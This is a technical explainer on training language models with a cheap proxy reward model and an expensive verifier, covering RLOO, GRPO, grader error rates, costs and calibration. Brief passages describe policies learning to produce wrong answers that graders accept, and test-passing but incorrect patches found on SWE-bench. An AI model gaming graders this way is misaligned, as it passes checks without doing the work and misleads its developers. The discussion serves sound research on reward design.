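# Training Language Models with a Cheap Reward Model and an Expensive Verifier

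## How a grade becomes a change in the model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on grades instead of worked examples. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader gives each response a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning on models that can already predict text and follow instructions, for instance to improve their mathematics or programming.

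The most trusted graders, such as a long test suite, a strong reasoning model acting as judge, or a human expert, are often slow or expensive, and training needs many grades. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced one of the two algorithms described below, used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 responses to each, so a single pass would take more than nine million grades. Many developers therefore add a small learned model that predicts the trusted grader's verdict. The trusted grader is called the *verifier* and the small model is called the *proxy*. The central problem is to tell which ways of combining the two still improve what the verifier measures and which shift the training towards the proxy's mistakes.

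### A coding agent with two graders

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files. Its prompt is a bug report and the code repository. Its response is everything it then does, ending in a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service that runs such agents in production training, sets out the usual grading routine. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts the patch, applies it in a separate isolated environment (a sandbox) and runs tests there. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines the grade as 1 if the held-out tests pass and 0 otherwise.

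The proxy in this example is a reward head, a small output layer that turns a language model's internal state into one score. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) gets the same kind of score without adding a layer. Its model takes the agent's whole record of work as input and outputs YES or NO to indicate whether the agent fixed the bug. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so it lies between 0 and 1, and computing it requires no sandbox.

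Suppose the reward head scores a patch in a fraction of a second and the full test suite takes minutes. In practice, tests can be quicker. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 10 to 16 seconds per patch for computing the test-based reward, plus roughly 23 to 90 seconds to prepare each environment. A learned grader can also be the slower one. Across the three graders that Zeng and colleagues timed, grading took 41 to 180 seconds per attempt, and the slowest was their own learned verifier, which sends out sub-agents to read the repository. The agent itself took 2,308 seconds (about 38 minutes) per attempt, so whether a second grader is worthwhile depends on the case.

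### The policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is what chooses actions. Here it is the language model, treated as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, with weights $\theta$. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for treating the whole response as a single action, since the grade arrives only at the end.

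The aim is to raise the average reward, meaning the average grade $r(x,y)$ over responses that the policy would write. For one prompt this is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Nobody can sum over every possible response, but a small piece of calculus turns the slope of that sum into something a computer can estimate from samples. Because $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

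The trainer updates the model's weights using the *policy gradient*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) splits it into two parts. The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make response $y$ more likely. The number in front of it sets how far to move, and its sign determines whether $y$ becomes more or less likely. The trainer samples some responses, multiplies the two parts for each, and averages the results.

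The algorithm uses the grade only as a multiplier on the model's update. It doesn't require information about how the grade would change if the response changed slightly, so a test suite, which is not differentiable, can serve as a grader just as well as a neural network can.

Multiplying $\nabla \log \pi$ by the raw grade makes the updates noisy, however. Take a toy model with one adjustable weight and two possible responses, A and B, each with probability one half. Raising the weight makes A more likely, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Suppose the grader gives A 11 points and B 10. A sample of A then contributes $11 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, and a sample of B contributes $10 \times (-0.5) = -5$. The average is 0.25, which correctly makes A slightly more likely, but each single sample produces an update at least 20 times that size, in a direction that depends on which response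 was sampled.

The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, an estimate of the typical grade for that prompt, and multiply by $r - b$ instead. With $b = 10.5$, a sample of A contributes $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and a sample of B contributes $(-0.5) \times (-0.5) = 0.25$, both equal to the correct average. Subtracting the baseline does not change that average because probabilities sum to one, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over all responses is the slope of a constant, which is zero. This argument requires a baseline that does not depend on the response it is applied to.

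The *advantage*, $r - b$, is how much higher a response scored than the baseline. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

### RLOO and GRPO

PPO, for years the standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict the baseline. As *DeepSeekMath* points out, that network is typically about as large as the policy. Instead of training this network, RLOO and GRPO sample a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compare them with one another.

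RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) takes as the baseline for each response the mean grade of the *other* responses in its group:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j .$$

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) subtracts the mean $\bar r$ of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

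Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts at one bug and the tests pass on one of them. The grades are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

| | Passing patch | Each failing patch |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1/3 = −0.33 |
| GRPO | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |

Within this group, the two algorithms differ only in scale. Both give the passing patch three times the weight of a failing one, with the opposite sign. GRPO's mean includes the response's own grade, but Lambert shows that this only multiplies every advantage by $(G-1)/G$, which a slightly larger step size offsets.

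The division by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much different prompts count. In a group of sixteen attempts, GRPO gives a success an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only one and 1 if eight attempts pass. RLOO gives 1 and 0.53. A lone success therefore counts nearly four times as much as a success in an evenly split group under GRPO, but less than twice as much under RLOO. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that the division biases the objective without improving results, and omits it from its main experiments. Lambert agrees that the division introduces bias but sees a drawback to removing it, because prompts where only a few attempts succeed are often the hardest ones and count for less without it.

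If all four patches fail or all four pass, every grade equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. (In GRPO the standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, notes that these groups are common even when the verifier is correct. For example, an agent that solves a given bug one time in ten gets identical grades in 66% of groups of four and 19% of groups of sixteen. At 38 minutes per attempt, a wasted group of four uses about two and a half hours of agent time.

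Many training runs also subtract a *KL penalty*, which is a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the copy's. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the copy, which limits how much it can change to raise its grade, but Lambert reports that many recent recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty.

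### Bias and variance

A gradient computed from a handful of samples is an estimate of the true gradient. Its *variance* is how much it changes from one batch of samples to the next, and its *bias* is the difference between its long-run average and the true gradient. When there are two graders, the gradient to treat as true is the one we would get if the verifier graded every response.

The toy model illustrates the difference between variance and bias. The true gradient there was 0.25. With correct grades and no baseline, single samples gave 5.5 or −5, so the estimate is unbiased but has a standard deviation of 5.25. If a cheap grader gives B 12 instead of 10, and the baseline is 11.5, every sample contributes exactly −0.25, so the estimate has no variance but has the wrong sign.

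| Samples averaged | Typical error, correct grades without a baseline | Typical error, B overrated, with a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Averaging over $n$ samples divides the scatter by $\sqrt n$ but does not change the bias. Below about 110 samples, the biased estimate is the closer of the two by this measure, which makes a smooth and slightly wrong grader tempting. Over a long run, the biased grader does worse, because scatter pushes the weights in a different direction at each update and much of it cancels, while a persistent bias pushes them the same way every time.

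Ahmadian and colleagues tested this trade-off directly. PPO has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how far the algorithm relies on its value network's predictions (less variance, more bias) and how far on the reward the response finally received. In their runs with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a chat dataset, the reward fell steadily as they moved $\lambda$ away from the unbiased end. They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so the variance is modest and reducing it doesn't justify the added bias. This may carry over less well to a coding agent, because pass-or-fail grades scatter more than the smooth scores of a chat reward model, and Lambert notes that such sparse rewards raise the variance.

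### Error rates

Bias in the gradient often comes from wrong grades. A grader that accepts or rejects responses has two error rates. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong responses it accepts, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of correct responses it rejects. A reward head outputs a score, so it has these rates only once someone picks a threshold, such as 0.5, above which a score counts as acceptance.

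The *Youden index*, $J$, combines the two:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}.$$

Equivalently, $J$ is the true-positive rate (the share of correct responses accepted) minus the false-positive rate. A perfect grader has $J = 1$, and a grader that accepts everything or decides at random has $J = 0$. A grader with negative $J$ accepts a larger share of wrong responses than of correct ones.

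Suppose the agent writes 1,000 patches, of which 200 are correct, and the proxy accepts 170 of the correct ones and 80 of the wrong ones. Its false-negative rate is 15%, its false-positive rate is 10% and $J$ is 0.75, but 80 of the 250 accepted patches are wrong, nearly a third. On harder bugs, where only 20 patches in 1,000 are correct, a proxy with the same error rates would accept 17 correct patches and 98 wrong ones. The chance that an accepted patch is correct therefore depends on how often the agent writes correct patches, as well as on the proxy's error rates.

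$J$ also doesn't show whether a grader's errors are mostly wrong answers accepted or correct answers rejected. In one study of mathematics problems that Gupta and Joshi cover, a language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a $J$ of 0.50. A reward model in another study had a fairly similar $J$ of 0.59 but erred mostly in the other direction, accepting 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. The direction matters for training, especially when the policy can learn to produce the wrong answers that get accepted.

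Measuring any of these rates requires knowing which responses are correct. A proxy's rates are normally measured against the verifier's verdicts, but the verifier only approximates what the designer wants. Shum and colleagues observe that tests taken from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes have nothing to do with the bug in question. Tests also accept bad patches. Gupta and Joshi describe work in which, for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 human-checked bugs, an attacker found a patch that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests. A proxy that matched those tests perfectly would have a measured $J$ of 1 and still accept the same bad patches.

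## Deciding whether one grader is enough

A developer with a trusted but expensive verifier has three options. They can grade every response with the verifier. They can use the proxy for all the training grades and save the verifier for a final test of the trained model. Or they can use both during training, for example by grading every response with the proxy and a few with the verifier.

If the verifier is the only grader, its errors are the only grading errors the policy learns from, and nobody has to build, test and update a second model. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and recommends test results as the main reward wherever tests can run, with learned scores in a supporting role. It classes writing a short program from a description as a task that takes little compute to verify, so a proxy would save little there,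 while fixing a bug in a whole repository takes a lot of compute to verify.

Using the proxy alone makes the most sense where the verifier cannot run. A test suite needs a working environment for each repository, and Zeng and colleagues note that even advanced automated pipelines can build one for only a limited share of repositories. They trained a 9-billion-parameter coding model only on scores from their proxy, a learned verifier, and trained the same starting model on real test results. The proxy-trained model fixed 62.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4% for the test-trained model. The figures were 50.0% and 51.3% on a multilingual benchmark, and 35.2% and 35.7% on SWE-bench Pro.

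That result depended on a strong proxy, which also had a reference patch for every bug to compare against. With a weaker learned grader in its place, the model scored 60.6%, 47.3% and 34.1% after reinforcement learning, no better than the 60.6%, 47.7% and 35.3% it scored before.

The argument for using both graders starts with a gap in accuracy. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares graders on pairs of responses designed to expose a preference for style over content. A leading reward model with 8 billion parameters picked the better response 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model used as a judge, picked it 78.9% of the time. But a reasoning model writes out a long argument before each verdict, and Xu and colleagues consider it too slow and costly to call on every response during training.

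### When grading holds up the run

In a synchronous run, the trainer waits for the slowest grade in each batch before it updates the policy. In proof checking, the slowest grade can take far longer than a typical one. Lean is a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs line by line. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a cloud service for Lean, reports that a typical check takes well under a second. Yet *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking a batch of 1,024 proofs from a model in training took about 420 seconds, with 64 checkers running in parallel and a limit of 60 seconds per proof. Increasing the number of checkers from 32 to 64 raised throughput by 15%. Increasing it to 96 added less than 1%, as one would expect if the slowest proofs determine when the batch finishes.

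The wait matters less when everything else takes longer. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed each stage of training for a 14-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task. The table compares these timings with those from the Lean run and several coding agents.

| Task and grader | Share of time spent grading | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 5% | Gao and colleagues |
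| Coding agent, tests (per attempt) | 5–6% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Open-ended tasks, 7-billion-parameter judge | 7% | Gao and colleagues |
| Coding agent, learned verifier (per attempt) | 7% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Coding agent, one test suite | 8–11% | *Sandman* |
| Programming problems, tests | 13% | Gao and colleagues |
| Coding agent, two test suites | 38% | *Sandman* |
| Formal proofs, Lean | 40% | Milikic and colleagues |

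If grading takes a share $s$ of each step, an instant proxy speeds up the run by a factor of at most $1/(1-s)$. This limit is 1.05 for the mathematics run and 1.67 for the Lean run. Long responses reduce the possible gain further. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that when responses could run to 16,000 tokens, writing them took 84% of training time for a code model and 91% for a mathematics model, and that at 32,000 tokens or longer it took more than 95%.

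A large cut in grading time can therefore shorten training only slightly. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same policy once with a reward head on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and once with an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts. The reward head used 2.33 hours of judge time and the larger judge used 24.98, more than ten times as much. But the whole run with the larger judge took only 1.26 times as long (11 hours 12 minutes, compared with 8 hours 52 minutes), because grading calls ran in parallel and the rest of the training took its usual time.

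The cheaper grader, a reward head, also produced the better policy, which scored 0.643 against 0.594 for the policy trained with the larger judge. GPT-4o did the final scoring and had also supplied about $2.43 worth of labels for fitting the reward head. The judge was slower, and on a fixed set of responses it matched GPT-4o's verdicts far less well than this kind of reward head did.

A developer can also reduce the wait without a proxy. Gao and colleagues grade each response as soon as it is complete, while the policy is still writing others. The production system in *Sandman* trains asynchronously, updating the policy from finished groups while other attempts continue. This can keep a slow test suite from holding up training, although a waiting attempt still occupies a slot. Gao and colleagues warn that asynchronous training often reduces accuracy, because some responses come from an outdated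 version of the policy.

A shorter time limit is simpler still, but it counts slow correct answers as failures. When Milikic and colleagues rechecked 870 timed-out proofs with a 600-second limit, 797 got a verdict and 58% of those were valid. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which compares limits of 5 to 30 seconds, is more favourable to short ones, arguing that they push the model towards concise proofs and may help it generalise.

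Milikic and colleagues compared a short limit with using both graders. Their proxy, a pair of language models that predict Lean's verdict, runs alongside Lean and finishes after about 90 seconds. The trainer then keeps the Lean verdicts that have arrived (about 43% of the batch) and uses predictions for the rest. All three versions below started from a model that solved 53.8% of 488 problems on the first attempt.

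| Grades used in training | Time per step | Solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, 60-second limit | 1,050 s | 62.4% |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 720 s | 59.8% |
| Lean plus proxy | 720 s | 62.2% |

At equal speed, using the proxy's guesses for slow proofs worked better than failing all of them. A much longer run might not go as well, since the share of wrong proofs that the proxy accepted rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 28.9% at step 250. Training the proxy also took 4.84 million labelled programs, and Milikic and colleagues expect less benefit for laboratories with many more processors for running Lean.

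### When almost every attempt fails

The policy learns little from pass-or-fail grades when nearly every attempt fails, and a proxy's finer scores can separate attempts that the verifier grades the same. Before adding a proxy, though, it helps to know why the attempts fail. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a coding agent trained on pass-or-fail test results. Early in training, the agent sometimes wrote and rewrote its own tests until it was cut off, without submitting a patch. These attempts scored zero, and as the zeros accumulated, training eventually collapsed. Yet about 24% of the cut-off attempts already contained a working fix. The developers solved the problem without a second grader by making the agent submit whatever it had and adjusting the reward to match.

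### How good a cheap grader has to be

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on cost in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained models on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, and PRBench, which covers law and finance. Each task has a rubric of weighted criteria. A grader decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is roughly the total weight of those criteria as a fraction of the maximum.

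Plesner and colleagues used three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, as reference judges, which is the verifier's role. They screened 52 cheaper or faster grading set-ups against Claude's verdicts and selected 12 models, from small open-weight ones to the expensive Grok 4.20. Each selected model was then the only grader in its own training runs, so the runs test the proxy-only option, with off-the-shelf language models in place of a trained reward head. The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and the 8-billion version on PRBench. Some runs never finished because of unstable services or grading costs.

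The reference judges scored the trained policies. For the 8-billion model, Plesner and colleagues calculated how much of the available improvement, or *uplift*, each grader delivered:

$$\text{uplift} = \frac{\text{score with this grader} - \text{score before training}}{\text{score with the best tested grader} - \text{score before training}}.$$

The paper highlights two choices of grader. The balanced choice is Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model. The cheapest choice is whichever grader costs least while matching the reference judge on at least 80% of criteria. The averages below cover 18 combinations of dataset, difficulty and reference judge.

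| Choice | Gap to the best tested grader | Uplift kept | Saving in grading cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.010 | 95% | 98.8% |
| Cheapest | 0.027 | 82% | 99.7% |

The cheapest choice kept only 46% of the uplift on the HealthBench split that mixes hard and ordinary tasks. Dropping the 80% requirement barely changed its average.

Training with some graders made the policy worse. LFM2 24B matched the reference judges on about half of the criteria in the hard HealthBench tasks. With it as the grader, the 8-billion-parameter policy still improved from 0.16 to 0.21, but the 1.7-billion-parameter policy fell from 0.08 to 0.03, and its responses shrank to about one token. Higher agreement with the judges did not guarantee improvement either. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 score of 0.76 on those tasks (F1 combines the share of accepted criteria that should have been accepted with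 the share of criteria that should have been accepted and were). The 8-billion-parameter policy reached 0.34 with Gemma as its grader but dropped to 0.08 with Qwen3, and Plesner and colleagues could not establish why.

The main limitation is that no policy was trained on the reference judges' grades. The 0.010 gap is measured against the best of the tested graders, and a policy trained with the verifier itself might have scored higher. Plesner and colleagues also made both choices in retrospect. They picked Gemma 4 26B because its policies had scored well, so a developer with new tasks could not have known to choose it. Without controlled repeats, a difference as small as 0.010 could be chance. The results are good evidence that a more expensive grader is not always better for training, but they don't show how much worse a policy does when it is trained on a proxy instead of the verifier.

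### A worked budget

Plesner and colleagues give prices for grading HealthBench responses: $133.20 per thousand with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 per thousand with Gemma 4 26B. A run of 100 steps, with 120 prompts per step and 8 responses to each, produces 96,000 responses. If the proxy grades all $N$ responses at a price of $c_p$ each, and the verifier checks a fraction $q$ of them at $c_v$ each, the bill is

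$$N(c_p + q\,c_v).$$

| Grading | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on everything | 96 × $133.20 | $12,787 |
| Gemma on everything | 96 × $0.45 | $43 |
| Gemma on everything, Claude on 5% | $43.20 + 4.8 × $133.20 | $683 |

Nearly 94% of the $683 pays for the 4,800 reference checks, so an even cheaper proxy would barely reduce the total. The value of those checks depends on how the trainer chooses which responses to check and how it uses the results. If the proxy needs training, labelling 5,000 responses at Claude's price would add $666, about as much as the checks cost.

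The verifier could also be made cheaper. Claude's grades are expensive partly because it judged one criterion per call, so it reread the conversation nearly twelve times per response. Grading up to three criteria per call, with less reasoning, would use over 60% fewer tokens. In the screening, Claude's verdicts under this cheaper routine matched its more careful ones on 95.5% of criteria.

Test suites can cost little to run compared with the GPUs. *Sandman* estimates that sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs in its production runs. That includes the sandboxes the agent works in, which a proxy would not replace.

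### Choosing between the options

Deciding whether one grader is enough requires a short run with only the verifier, to measure the fraction of each step spent waiting for grades and the fraction of the total cost spent on grading. If both are around a tenth or less, as in several of the coding runs above, a proxy can save little time or money and adds a new source of error. If delay is the only problem, the first thing to try is overlapping grading with generation. A shorter time limit is also reasonable once someone has checked how many of the timed-out responses were correct.

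The verdicts also need checking before anyone trains a proxy to predict them. In *Sandman*, 15 of 500 reference patches received different verdicts under different execution conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. A proxy trained on such verdicts would learn to predict faults in the test set-up as well as code quality.

If the verifier is too expensive to grade every response, the budget formula gives the share that the developer can afford to verify. For the run above, a budget of $2,000 covers about 15%. Using both graders suits cases like this, where the developer can afford to verify at least a few per cent of responses but not all of them. Using only the proxy suits tasks where the verifier cannot run during training, as long as the developer can still get some trusted grades for the policy's own responses. Good agreement on a fixed set of responses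 is not enough, as the Qwen3 8B grader showed. Before committing to a long run, the developer should therefore try the proxy in a short one and have the verifier score the resulting policy.

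## Building the proxy and testing it before training

A developer builds a proxy by collecting responses, grading each one with the verifier, and training a small model to predict the grades. The model's form determines what its score means and how the trainer can use it.

### Forms of proxy

Many proxies are scalar heads that learn from pairs. The developer takes two responses to the same prompt, one that the verifier accepted ($y_c$) and one that it rejected ($y_r$), and the head scores each separately. Training minimises the *Bradley-Terry loss*, which Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, give as

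$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference between two scores into the probability that the first response is better. If the accepted response leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the rejected response leads by 2, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes training a proxy for programming tasks on such pairs, which are built from responses that a policy generated during reinforcement learning.

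SWE-RM, the YES-or-NO grader, learns from single responses, which Shum and colleagues label YES if the patch passed the tests and NO if it failed. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. If the model gives YES a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 if the patch passed and 1.61 if it failed. Over many similar patches, the average loss is lowest when the YES probability, which is the model's score, equals the share that pass, so the score estimates the probability that a patch passes.

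A pairwise comparer reads the prompt and two responses together and outputs an estimate of the difference in their scores. Xu and colleagues train one with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the model's output where the loss would normally subtract one response's score from the other's. They present every pair in both orders so that the model doesn't learn to favour whichever response comes first. Differences are enough for RLOO, because a response's advantage is the average difference between its score and those of the other responses in the group. The drawback is the number of comparisons, since a group of 16 responses contains 120 pairs.

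The proxy that takes the least compute to train is a logistic probe on a frozen language model. The developer runs the model over the prompt and response, takes the vector of internal activations $h$ at the last token, and fits only the weights $w$ and bias $b$ in $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. Xie and colleagues fitted such probes to GPT-4o's verdicts on individual rubric criteria. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. On science questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.443 when it wrote out its verdicts, 0.449 when they used its YES and NO probabilities, and 0.835 with a probe. Fine-tuning the whole model on GPT-4o's verdicts raised the score only to 0.708 for written verdicts and 0.520 for probabilities. The probe needed few labels, reaching 0.805 with 100 training questions and 0.834 with 1,000.

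Developers can also combine these forms. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) first trains a language model with the Bradley-Terry loss on 95,017 pairs, then freezes it and fits five linear probes, each for a different aspect of quality.

### Scores without an absolute zero

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. As Xu and colleagues point out, adding any amount $s(x)$ that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged:

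$$\big[r(x,y_c) + s(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_r) + s(x)\big] = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r).$$

Training on comparisons therefore can't determine $s(x)$. A reward head could give two patches for one bug scores of 7 and 5, give two patches for another bug −3 and −5 even though they are just as good as the first two, and have the same loss on both pairs. So you can't read a score of 0 as a fail or a score of 1 as a pass.

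RLOO and GRPO subtract a baseline computed from responses to the same prompt, so the offset cancels only if the same source scores every response in the group. Suppose the proxy gives three failing patches scores of 7, 6 and 5, and the verifier gives a fourth patch a score of 1 because it passes the tests. The passing patch has the lowest reward in the group, so its RLOO advantage is 1 − 6 = −5 and training makes it less likely.

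Adding the proxy's score to the 0/1 grade of every response removes the offset problem but leaves a scale problem. If a passing patch has a proxy score of 5 and a failing patch has 7, the sums are 6 and 7, so the failing patch still gets the higher reward. For this kind of reason, Tao and colleagues rescale the proxy's scores before combining them with the verifier's grades. A model trained to predict 0/1 grades directly outputs probabilities, which have a fixed zero and scale but can still be wrong.

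### Measuring ranking and calibration

The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a proxy ranks responses. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If three correct patches score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three wrong ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the correct patch scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Random scores give 0.5.

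A proxy is *calibrated* if its scores match the observed pass rates, so that 70% of the patches scoring 0.7 pass. To compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the developer sorts $n$ responses into bins by score (Shum and colleagues use ten) and averages the gap in each bin, weighted by the number of responses $n_m$ in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{share correct}_m - \text{mean score}_m\,\big|.$$

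If 50 patches have a mean score of 0.9 and 35 of them pass, the gap between mean score and pass rate is 0.2. If another 50 have a mean score of 0.2 and 10 pass, the gap is zero, and the expected calibration error (ECE) over all 100 is 0.1.

AUC and ECE are largely independent. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged but usually ruins the calibration. A proxy that gives every response the average pass rate has an ECE of zero but an AUC of only 0.5. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training lowered an agent's average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, closer to the success rate of 0.057. Much of the improvement in ECE came from the agent learning how rare success was, and the AUC rose by only 0.05 to 0.10.

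A proxy can have a good ECE and a good AUC and still be useless for training. Suppose it scores ten patches for an easy bug at 0.9 each, and nine pass, then scores ten patches for a hard bug at 0.1 each, and one passes. The ECE is zero and the AUC over all 20 patches is 0.90, but the policy learns nothing because every patch for the same bug has the same score. This is a counterexample to the argument by Shum and colleagues that a perfectly calibrated score gives the correct policy gradient on average. The score would have to match each individual response's chance of success, which is a much stronger condition than a low ECE.

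For RLOO and GRPO, the AUC within each prompt is more relevant. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both overall and within-problem AUC for a value network that predicts whether an attempt at a mathematics problem will succeed. From the first 256 tokens of each attempt, the overall AUC was 0.958, but the within-problem AUC was 0.526, barely better than chance. The network's predictions separated hard problems from easy ones but hardly separated successful from failed attempts at the same problem. From the first 4,096 tokens, the overall AUC was 0.976 and the within-problem AUC was 0.836.

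### Two reward models with the same best-of-n result

Developers often judge a proxy by *best-of-n* selection: they sample $n$ attempts, keep the one with the highest score, and count how often it is correct. In December 2025, Shum and colleagues showed that this can be a poor guide to training. Two reward models raised the share of solved bugs by almost the same amount, 4.7 points for model A and 4.5 for model B, but A's AUC was 0.095 higher and its ECE was about a third of B's. Training went smoothly with rewards from A, but became unstable and collapsed with rewards from B.

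Best-of-n depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas training uses every score in the group. B scored some correct patches low and some wrong patches high. These errors don't affect best-of-n if a correct patch still scores highest, but each one distorts the advantages used in training.

The comparison doesn't show whether ranking or calibration caused the collapse, because B was worse at both. The models also learned from different data, though each had 20,000 examples. A's came from several agents and bug collections, with two passing attempts for every failing one. B's came from an outside agent working on a single collection, with four failing attempts for every passing one.

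Xie and colleagues found another case where a better test result led to worse training. Their probes on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4o slightly better than the probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with macro-F1 scores of 0.851 and 0.864 compared with 0.835. Yet the policies trained with the two larger probes scored 0.588 and 0.506, while the policy trained with the smallest scored 0.643, possibly because the larger probes gave more responses scores close to the limit, which left GRPO with smaller differences within each group.

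### Choosing the training examples

In Shum and colleagues' experiments, adding labelled examples improved calibration most. SWE-RM had an expected calibration error of 0.481 when trained on 500 examples, about seven times its error when trained on 100,000. With fewer than 5,000 examples, best-of-$n$ results could get worse as $n$ grew, because a larger group is more likely to contain a wrong patch with a high score. Best-of-$n$ results improved little beyond 25,000 examples, but the scores of passing and failing attempts kept moving further apart.

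Shum and colleagues then kept the number of examples fixed and varied the ratio of passing to failing attempts. They tested each version on attempts by two coding agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Passing : failing | AUC, Flash | ECE, Flash | AUC, Max | ECE, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 0.755 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 0.734 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 0.736 | 0.371 |
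| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 0.742 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 0.738 | 0.541 |

The ratio affected calibration much more than ranking, probably because the model learns how common success is in its training data. At 1:8, only 11% of the examples pass, while Max solves 67% of the test bugs on a single attempt. This 56-point gap is close to the measured ECE of 0.541. The 2:1 ratio may therefore have worked best because these agents succeed often, and it could inflate the scores of an agent that usually fails.

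If the proxy's training examples differ from the policy's outputs only in pass rate, the developer can correct the proxy's scores without retraining it. For example, if the training examples pass two times in three (odds of 2) and the policy's outputs pass one time in five (odds of 0.25), the developer multiplies the odds of every score by 0.25/2 = 0.125. A score of 0.8 (odds of 4) then becomes 0.33 (odds of 0.5).

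The source of the responses matters too. Shum and colleagues compared responses from the agent being graded, responses from Claude Sonnet 4, and a mixture of the two. The mixture gave the highest AUC for both agents, 0.804 for Flash and 0.751 for Max, about 0.02 above the alternatives. It also gave Flash the lowest ECE, 0.033, compared with 0.148 for the agent's own responses and 0.113 for Claude's. For Max, the agent's own responses gave a slightly lower ECE than the mixture (0.067 compared with 0.082) and a slightly better best-of-32 result.

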